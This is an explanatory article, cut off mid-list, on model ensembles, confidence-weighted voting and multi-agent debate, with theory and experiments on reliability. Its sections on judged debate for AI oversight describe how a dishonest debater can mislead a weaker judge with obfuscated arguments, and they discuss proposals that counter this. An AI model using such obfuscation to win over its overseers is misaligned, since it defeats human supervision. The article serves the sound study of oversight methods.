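# Model ensembles and multi-model debate as ways to make language-model answers more reliable

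## What ensembles and debates between models are meant to do

An ensemble of language models is a group of several models, or several versions of one model, that answer the same question separately. A fixed rule then combines their answers into one, which can be a plain vote or a vote that gives more weight to answers with higher confidence. In a debate, the models also read and often criticise one another's answers before a vote or a judge decides the final answer. These methods are meant to give correct answers more often than a single model does. How well they work depends largely on whether models are more confident when they are right and whether they can spot each other's mistakes.

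Combining predictors is older than language models, and in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2000) explained why it works. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took a vote among many answers from one language model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had a different purpose when they proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted to help people oversee AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) later turned debate into a method for getting more accurate answers in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

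### The trouble with a single answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its prose can be equally smooth whether it is stating a well-known fact or guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing a hard exam. They argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

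The wording of a model's answer is a weak sign of whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key reference missing. Two raters marked which answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Three quarters of the wrong answers contained none. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Half of the prompts lacked information on purpose, so these error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

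Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for subtler signs in the output of one small model that runs on consumer devices. They trained a classifier on fifteen features visible to users, including length, readability and stated confidence, but it distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones barely better than chance. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, which may differ. In experiments with older models, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

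If one answer carries no reliable mark of its own quality, a second and third answer to the same question might supply one.

### Majority vote

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a multiple-choice question that anyone can check. A positive integer is written on each of the six faces of a cube. Each corner is labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1,001. What is the sum of the six face numbers? The options are (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1,001 and (D) 31.

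The right answer is D. The sum of the eight products equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. The only way to write 1,001 as a product of three whole numbers above 1 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. A solver who forgets one pair of faces could add only 7 and 11 and choose A.

Suppose five models answer this question. Models 1, 2 and 3 choose A, and models 4 and 5 choose D. (These answers, and the confidence figures further down, are invented.) A majority vote gives each model one vote and takes the most common answer, so it returns A, which is wrong. Despite the name, the winner does not need more than half of the votes. If models 1, 2 and 3 had chosen A, B and C, D would have won with two votes.

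Voting depends on the models failing on different questions, or at least giving different wrong answers. Dietterich illustrates this with three classifiers. If they are identical, they are all wrong whenever one is, and the vote adds nothing. If their errors are unrelated, two correct classifiers can outvote a mistaken one. Researchers call errors correlated when different models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

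A single model can also supply all the votes. In self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues, one model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer wins. The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning, and the software picks each next token partly at random so that the reasoning varies between attempts. Wang and colleagues call this a "self-ensemble". It relies on the assumption that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. This assumption is weakest where the model has a settled misconception, which can recur in many samples. The method also needs final answers that software can match and count, such as a letter or a number.

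On the cube question, the vote failed although two of the five models had the right answer. A group's oracle accuracy is the share of questions that at least one of its models answers correctly. No method that only chooses among the models' existing answers can exceed it, so the difference between oracle accuracy and the vote's accuracy is the most that a better way of choosing could add.

### Confidence-weighted selection among fine-tuned models

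A better way to choose among the models' answers might be to trust the models with higher confidence. The models are usually fine-tuned versions of a single model. A developer first trains that model on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the model's parameters to make similar outputs more likely. A developer might fine-tune one version of the general model on many competition problems, another on school textbooks, and another on computer code.

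Such versions can differ in what they get right because they were trained on different material. They can differ even when the material comes from one source, if each version trains on its own random sample, an old statistical method for keeping an ensemble's members from making the same errors. But all the versions share the original model's general training. A falsehood learned there may remain in every version, so how far fine-tuning makes their errors differ has to be measured in each case.

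Let the five models of the cube example be five such versions, each attaching a confidence score to its answer, that is, a number meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. Models 1, 2 and 3, which chose A, have scores of 60%, 60% and 55%. Models 4 and 5, which chose D, have 90% and 80%. Confidence-weighted selection gives answers with higher scores more weight, and there is more than one way to do it:

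- Taking the answer of the single most confident model gives D.
- Adding up the scores gives A, by 175 to 170.
- Adding up log-odds gives D by a wide margin. The log-odds of a score p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about 2.2 for 90% and 0.4 for 60%. D collects about 3.6 and A about 1.0.

Under the log-odds rule, one model at 90% outweighs five models at 60%, a model at 50% has no influence, and a model below 50% counts against its own answer. This holds for two competing answers; with more, the formula adds a term for their number. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of weight but base it on each model's estimated reliability over many questions instead of its confidence in the current answer. Their toy example also has five models, three of which favour a wrong answer but are outvoted once the votes are weighted.

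All of this assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. If models 1, 2 and 3 had each given a confidence of 95%, all three rules would have returned the wrong answer and made it look more authoritative than the plain vote did.

### Where the scores come from

There are three common sources of confidence scores, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier research by them.

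At each step, a language model computes **token probabilities**, one for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the score for answer D can be the probability of the letter D at the point where the answer goes. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface may not disclose these probabilities.

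A model can state its own confidence if the prompt asks for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This works with any model, but the stated probability is generated text, like the rest of the answer.

**Agreement among samples** scores an answer by how often the model gives it when asked the same question repeatedly. If the model answers ten times and seven of the answers are D, D scores 70%. This requires generating ten answers instead of one. If the model makes the same mistake all ten times, the wrong answer scores 100%.

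Researchers also combine the sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one score that groups several samples by their answer and averages the model's stated confidence within the largest group. Another score applies where the model writes its confidence as a decimal. It averages the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model wrote.

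### Calibration and discrimination

One of two separate ways to judge a confidence score is by its calibration, or how closely confidence matches actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as calibrated if, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

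Expected calibration error averages such gaps. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 of them right, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the expected calibration error over all 200 answers is 10 points.

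Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Kim and Kang point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale.

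A model's confidence scores can rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives each right answer 95% confidence and each wrong answer 85%, the ranking is perfect, but the average confidence is 90%, far above the accuracy of 50%. If a second model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to keep.

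Discrimination may be enough for choosing among samples from one model. Choosing among different models is harder because a given score has to mean the same thing for each of them. If one fine-tuned version scores every answer 20 points too high, some of its wrong answers will outscore other models' correct ones, even if it ranks its own answers well.

### Multi-agent debate

Voting and weighting leave the models' answers as they are, whereas in multi-agent debate the models can change them. An "agent" here is one model, or one running copy of a model, that takes part in the exchange. The procedure for the cube question is as follows.

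1. Each of the five models answers alone and writes out its reasoning, so the debate starts from three votes for A and two for D.
2. The software copies the other models' answers and reasons into each model's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each model writes a new answer, which may be the old one. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for further rounds.
4. A majority vote over the last set of answers decides.

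Debate with no rounds of revision is a majority vote, as Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) note when comparing the two in *Debate or Vote*. In some versions of debate, each model sees the answers of all the others. In other versions, each model sees only a few of them, or a central model gathers the answers and writes the revised one.

When the debate goes well, model 4 points out that a cube has three pairs of opposite faces and that the answer 18 counts only two. This is a critique, a model's written account of what is wrong with its own or another model's answer. Models 1, 2 and 3 check the count, find the missing 13 and switch to D. Many versions of the procedure include no explicit request for a critique, so each model has to find the flaw by comparing the others' reasoning with its own.

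The rules don't guarantee the good case. Models 4 and 5 may instead read three confident solutions that end in 18 and switch to A, which would remove the only correct answers in the group. Debate therefore depends on each model recognising good objections and keeping a correct answer when the objections are bad or the majority disagrees. But unlike selection, debate can produce an answer that no model gave at the start.

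Debate also generates more text than voting. Five models that each answer once and revise twice write fifteen responses, while the vote needed five. A fair comparison at matched compute allows each method the same amount of model output, so it would compare this debate with a vote over roughly fifteen answers of similar length.

### Judged debate

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a human or a third model reads the exchange and picks a winner, whose answer becomes the final one. For the cube question, one debater defends D and the other defends A. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The first sets out the three factors, the second claims that 7 and 11 account for all the faces, and the first then asks which pair of faces the 13 belongs to. Some versions, such as the one in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), ask the judge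 for a probability instead of a verdict, so that a judge who has learned little from the exchange can report low confidence.

The judge usually knows less than the debaters. A judge who could work out the answer alone would have little need for the debate. In that same study, the judges had limited access to the text the questions were about and had to rely on what the debaters chose to quote from it. This fits the original purpose of debate, to let a person supervise a system that knows more than they do.

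It also means that the judge has to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one without being able to check everything. Irving and colleagues hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is clearly true for the cube question, since the judge only has to count pairs of faces. But when the decisive step is a long calculation or a passage that the judge cannot see, a fluent reply may be enough for the debater with the wrong answer to win.

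## What theory predicts for votes and debates

A theorem about voting or debate shows what follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show that language models meet them. Most of the disagreement over the results in this section is about whether the models do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when the majority of a jury is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose that five models answer a question with two options, and that each is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that one model is wrong tells us nothing about the others. The majority is right in three cases:

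- Exactly three models are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which models are right. The terms add up to 83.7%, which is the chance that the vote is right. With eleven such models the chance is 92.2%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

Voting lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time. If each of the five models is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16.3% of the time, and adding more models pushes that figure towards zero. At exactly 50%, a group of any size does no better than one model.

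With more than two options, the right answer can win without half of the votes. Choi and colleagues prove that it only has to be the most likely single answer, for example at 40% against 20% for each of three wrong options. Their proof applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. In this example, that is more than 100 voters. A smaller group may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

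The theorem is easy to misapply to benchmark scores, because it applies to the chance of a right answer on a single question, while a model's accuracy of, say, 70% is usually an average over many questions. If five models are each right 90% of the time on the same half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, each averages 70%, but their majority vote is right only 74.6% of the time. If the two figures are 100% and 40%, the average is still 70%, but the vote is right 65.9% of the time, which is worse than using one model.

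The same holds for self-consistency. If the model's most likely answer to a question is a misconception, a majority vote over a hundred samples is more likely to return it than a vote over five.

### Weights for voters of unequal skill

When some models are better than others, equal votes waste information. The best weights follow from basic probability. Take a question with two options that seem equally likely at the start. If a model that is right with probability p chooses D, the odds in favour of D become p to 1 − p, which is 9 to 1 for a 90% model. Independent votes multiply these odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Each model's vote should therefore have the log-odds of p as its weight,

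ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. This rule always picks the answer that is more likely to be right given all the votes, so no other rule that uses the same votes can do better on average. Rozza and colleagues credit it to Nitzan and Paroush.

A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. The 90% model therefore outweighs two 70% models (1.69 together) but not three (2.54).

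The formula assumes p is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. If the estimate is each model's own stated confidence, one overconfident model can make the group much less accurate. A model that states 99% confidence gets a weight of 4.60, but if it is right only 70% of the time, its weight should be 0.85. In a group with five other models that are right 70% of the time and state their confidence accurately, its weight exceeds their combined 4.24, so its answer always wins. The group is then right 70% of the time, whereas a plain vote of the same six models, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 83.7% of the time.

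If every model exaggerates equally, the same answer still wins, because doubling all the log-odds also doubles all the totals. Exaggeration does damage when some models exaggerate more than others, or when one model exaggerates more on some questions than on others.

The damage is worst near certainty because log-odds grow without limit. Raising stated confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to a model's weight, which is more than the full weight of a model at 90%. Rozza and colleagues, who estimate each model's reliability from patterns of agreement, keep their estimates between 2% and 98% to avoid infinite weights. The same cap on stated confidence would cut the overconfident model's weight to 3.89, and the five calibrated models could then outvote it.

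### Correlated errors

Both results assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely for models that learned from similar text. Rozza and colleagues also tried a version of their method in which each question may contain a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts a whole group of models. A rule that assumes independence would count the group's agreement as independent evidence for that answer.

For numerical forecasts, such as estimates of next year's inflation, there is a simple formula for the cost of correlation. Suppose that n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, that these errors average zero over many questions, and that each pair of errors has correlation r. If σ² is the variance of one forecast's error, the average of the n forecasts has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Independent forecasts would bring it down to σ²/n. The n correlated forecasts are therefore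 worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Take r = 0.77 as an illustration. Three models are then worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 here even for a thousand models.

It is tempting to apply this formula to votes as well, but it does not carry over directly. The error of an average depends only on how forecasts err in pairs. A majority vote depends on how often most of the group fails together, and the pairwise correlations do not settle that. Here are two invented groups of three models. In both groups each model is right 70% of the time and each pair of models has a correlation of 0.77:

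| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 65.2% | 60.3% |
| Exactly two right | 0% | 14.5% |
| Exactly one right | 14.5% | 0% |
| None right | 20.3% | 25.2% |
| **Majority right** | **65.2%** | **74.8%** |

Voting makes the first group worse than a single member and the second group better, so no single "effective number" of independent voters calculated from the correlation alone could describe both.

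Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do use the expression in a theorem about votes in *Learning from Self-Debate*, but only as part of an upper limit on the error rate. They show that the vote is wrong with a probability of at most K / (N_eff × Δ²), where N_eff is the expression above with r set to the highest correlation between any two models' answers. With two options and models that are each right 70% of the time, this limit is below 100% only when N_eff is above 12.5, so it doesn't constrain the error rate for groups of three or five.

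### Debate as a martingale

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate in which the language models' answers do not improve on average, even though debate is meant to improve them.

In their model, each agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution, then picks an answer according to those probabilities. After each round, the agent counts the answers given by itself and the agents it reads, and adds each answer's count to that answer's number.

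Suppose that five identical agents read one another, and that each starts with 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. Each has a 70% chance of being right, so on average 3.5 of the five answers are right. The expected belief after one round is

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

which is the belief they started with. In a particular debate it will move. If four agents happen to answer correctly, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. The gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale: given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value is the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves in this way.

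Choi and colleagues compare their result to the Pólya urn. An urn holds 7 red balls and 3 blue ones. You draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour. The share of red changes at random, and early draws matter most because each added ball changes the share more when the urn holds fewer balls. But the procedure doesn't favour red beyond its starting share. The debate is similar, except that the agents draw five balls at a time from the same mix.

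The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief among the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent sees only some of the others. In one of Choi and colleagues' counterexamples, four agents form a ring and each reads only itself and its two neighbours. Each agent starts with a 50% belief in the right answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly. After the update, that belief is 40% for agents 1, 2 and 4, while it is 20% for agent 3, which saw no right answer.

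From there, agent 3's expected belief should rise to 25% in the next round, because it reads two agents with higher beliefs than its own. Agents 2 and 4 should fall to 37.5%. The theorem therefore fails for individual agents in the ring, but the average of the four stays at 35%.

The result is also limited to each agent's belief and doesn't cover the final vote. In the example with five agents at 70%, a vote before the debate is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, the agents' average accuracy is still 70%, but a vote is right only 82.6% of the time. All five agents have read the same five answers and shifted in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. For agents that start at 30%, the vote improves slightly, from 16.3% to 17.4%. These small effects are consistent with Choi and colleagues' summary that "majority vote does essentially all the work".

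### If agents weigh reasons

The most important assumption is that the agents update by counting answers and ignoring the reasons for them. In the cube question from the previous section, an agent that answers D adds one to the count for D whether it gives a complete proof or guesses.

A language model that reads the proof could judge the argument as well as count votes. Someone who would never have thought of factorising 1,001 can still check that 7 × 11 × 13 gives 1,001 and that a cube has three pairs of opposite faces. If a model can recognise a correct argument that it could not have produced, one agent with a proof can rightly persuade four without one, and the martingale result no longer holds. The result also fails if a fluent but wrong argument is more persuasive than a correct one, in which case debate would tend to move agents towards the wrong answer.

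Liu and colleagues model this by having each agent add to its belief a second set of numbers, which they call its private critique of what it has read. Belief in the right answer then rises on average if the critique gives that answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does. In the earlier example of five agents at 70%, suppose the critique adds 2 to each agent's total. If 90% of that goes to the right answer, the expected belief rises to 72.4% after one round. It stays at 70% if the share is 70%, and falls to 67.6% if the share is 50%.

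Even a critique that keeps its advantage in every round has less effect each time, because the totals it adds to keep growing. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents also read more of the same material each round, so their errors become more correlated and the final vote helps less. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

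This shows only that debate helps if critiques are better than the beliefs they correct. Researchers would need to measure whether that is true in real models.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, still count the agents' answers but weight each one by the agent's stated confidence. Belief then drifts towards the right answer, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right. If right answers have twice the average weight of wrong ones, five agents that each have a 70% chance of being right put about 82% of the new weight on the right answer. As in a confidence-weighted vote, however, a confidently wrong agent would pull the whole group towards its answer.

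The other proposal is to start the debate from a more varied set of answers. The software samples more answers than it needs and keeps a subset with as many different ones as possible, so that the right answer is more likely to be present. The proof that this helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. Variety helps only if the agents can tell which answer is right, so the assumption is doubtful when they only count how often each answer appears. For example, if eight of ten samples are D, one is A and one is B, the most varied group of three has one of each, and agents that only count would no longer favor D.

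*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which one response that strongly fits the right answer makes the next round more accurate than it would have been without that response. This is consistent with the martingale result, because in Choi and colleagues' model belief in the right answer is also higher after one right answer than after none. A martingale only rules out an average gain over all the ways a round can go, including those in which no agent finds the answer. To predict an average gain, the rival theory, like Choi and colleagues' model, needs agents that respond more strongly to right answers than to wrong ones.

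Accuracy by round provides only a loose test of the martingale. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed mostly flat, though on formal logic questions the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, more than we would expect from a neutral process. Accuracy would also stay flat if agents were persuaded equally often by good and bad arguments, so flat accuracy does not show that agents ignore reasons.

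The proof also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that its quality is a matter of degree, so the theorem does not rule out that debate could improve creative writing. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model by grouping similar texts and counting the groups, but the proof does not cover this extension.

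### The case for judged debate

Judged debate relies on the same gap between finding an argument and checking it. Irving and colleagues used the theory of computational complexity to ask how far a weak judge could get with the help of two strong debaters. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question (polynomial time). The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle depends on the help available:

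- **Alone**, the judge can settle the problems in the class P, those that a fast algorithm can solve.
- **With one model that offers evidence**, the judge can settle those in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. A judge who cannot factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors.
- **With two debaters**, the judge can settle those in PSPACE, which includes every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

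Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The proof treats a debate as a game. In a debate with two statements, the first debater wins if there is a statement that the judge will accept no matter how the opponent replies. Longer debates add more layers of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". Any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a number of layers that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If both debaters play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins.

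Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 170. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the count, and she says 95 are below 500 and 75 are above. These add up to 170, so if the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false. Bob disputes the upper half, which really contains 73. Alice splits that half again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers with 100 digits, the debate would need only about 330 splits, although no computer could list all the primes in that range.

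The debate is short because it follows only one branch of the argument. The judge never sees the other branches and has to trust that Bob would have pointed to one of them if the error had been there. In the proof, Bob can always do this because he has unlimited computing power and can work out which half of each count is false. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

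### Obfuscated arguments

A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran, often on physics questions, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

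They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these two supporting claims is false, since fast tests show that the number is not prime. But she does not know which one, and if she could always tell, she could factor the number. She has to guess which claim to challenge, and the debate is likely to move on to a true one.

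The judge cannot reject every argument whose critic fails to name a faulty step, because a dishonest critic can also insist that a long, correct proof has a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain an error. Any step the judge checks will almost always be correct in either case.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more about ordinary questions, where a dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, and then argue for it. After many repetitions, the argument rests on several false claims, but neither the dishonest debater nor an honest opponent knows which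 ones they are.

They conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debater could itself have verified. This reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, which is NP with a judge who may also use random numbers, and removes almost all of debate's advantage over checking a single model's evidence. The experiments had too few participants to show how often AI debaters would use such arguments, but they showed that people can find the strategy and that improved rules had not stopped it.

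One way to avoid the problem is not to split the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible in practice because an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version that a person could follow is far too long to produce. Debaters would then have to split the argument and explore only part of it, which brings the problem back.

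### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits claims into smaller ones but no longer asks the honest critic to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true and how the truth of one is linked to the truth of the others. Alice must then pick a claim that Bob has misjudged and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges the last one.

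Suppose Alice says a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob does not know which range contains it, so he replies that each claim is 90% likely to be true but exactly one is false, which means her argument as a whole fails. To be rewarded, Alice would have to find a range where his 90% is badly wrong, but she does not know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks, the claim is probably true and Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gets almost nothing for hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

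The proof has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting from false answers and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

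Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has a stability of 4, so if each study has at most a 5% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A proof with a hundred steps that must all be correct is much less stable, since a 1% doubt about each step may add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. If Alice has only an unstable argument, Bob can defeat it with small doubts even when it is correct. The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. This is a real loss in mathematics, but perhaps a smaller one for questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

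An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

The guarantees also quickly become weak or computationally demanding. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With a stability ρ of 4 and ten levels, this is less than one four-millionth of the largest reward in the final round, and Bob's errors have to be even smaller for the soundness guarantee to be meaningful. A difference that small would be hard to detect in training. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but experiments would have to test whether a model would learn it.

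## Experiments on selecting answers by confidence

When researchers test several selection rules on the same models and questions, any difference in accuracy must come from the rules. Such an experiment shows less about whether a group of models is worth running at all. For that, the group has to beat its best single member, which should get as much computing power as the whole group. Most of the experiments below compare the group with its best member, but few equalize computing power.

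### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all the parameters of a large model five times produces five large models. LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, takes up 25 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five would need 125. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small correction to them. A model's parameters are arranged in matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

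W + α × B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Only B and A change during training, and the rank r is small. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 8 contain only 80,000 between them. The pair is called an adapter.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained five adapters for LLaMA-13B on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each adapter takes up 30 megabytes and consists of pairs of matrices. One matrix in each pair starts at zero, so every adapter begins with the unmodified model. The adapters become different during training because the other matrix starts from different random numbers and the training examples come in a different order. At test time, the software loads the large model once, runs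 each question through it with each adapter in turn, and averages the five sets of answer probabilities.

Averaging probabilities can give a different result from a vote. Suppose three adapters give answer D probabilities of 90%, 35% and 35%, and answer A 5%, 40% and 40%. A wins the vote two to one, but D has the higher average, at 53% against 28%. Averaging is therefore a mild form of confidence-weighted selection. An overconfident adapter can still lead to a wrong answer, but it never counts for more than one full vote, whereas log-odds weights have no upper limit.

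Five adapters together were usually more accurate and better calibrated than one. The results for the five-adapter ensembles also show how much overconfidence remained:

| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 6 points |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 7 points |
| ARC, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 9 points |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 19 points |
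| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 28 points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 40 points |

ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions on 57 subjects. Calibration was worst on the two MMLU sets, which had only about 400 training questions each. These were also the hardest sets, so the poor calibration could be due to the lack of training data, the difficulty, or both. Averaging five fine-tuned versions did not eliminate overconfidence.

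Adding more adapters, up to 20, kept improving the results by smaller and smaller amounts. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph also tried to prevent overconfidence during training by stopping early or by penalising adapters whose answers moved away from the original model's. These measures usually improved calibration, but strong versions could remove the benefit of the ensemble by making the adapters too similar.

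A year later, Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B, a model about half the size. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble became much less overconfident than single adapters during long training. On the two MMLU sets, they found no significant difference between five adapters and one, and they attributed this to the small amount of training data.

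Balabanov and Linander also used the ensemble to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. The averaged probabilities are split about evenly between A and D if one adapter gives A 95% and another gives D 95%, or if both give A and D 50% each. In the first case, the adapters have learned different things, and more training data might resolve the disagreement. In the second, each adapter is uncertain between the two answers. They measured the disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty (entropy) of the individual adapters from the entropy of the averaged probabilities. They used this measure to study what the models had learned, and did not test it as a way to choose answers.

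Both experiments used the average performance of a single adapter as the baseline. Sampling that adapter five times would not have been a useful alternative, because a model that answers with one letter already produces the probability of every letter in a single run. A larger model, or the same model allowed to reason before answering, would have been a fairer baseline. The adapter results are mainly of historical interest, because both base models are now several generations old and models that write out long solutions before answering do not readily provide option probabilities to average.

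### One model under four prompts

A cheaper way to get specialists is to give one model different prompts. Si and colleagues (2023), in *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts*, did this with Codex, an OpenAI model. MoRE stands for "mixture of reasoning experts", and the four experts are four ways of prompting Codex:

- The factual expert gets ten relevant passages from Wikipedia with each question.
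- The multi-hop expert, for questions that require several linked facts, sees examples with written-out reasoning.
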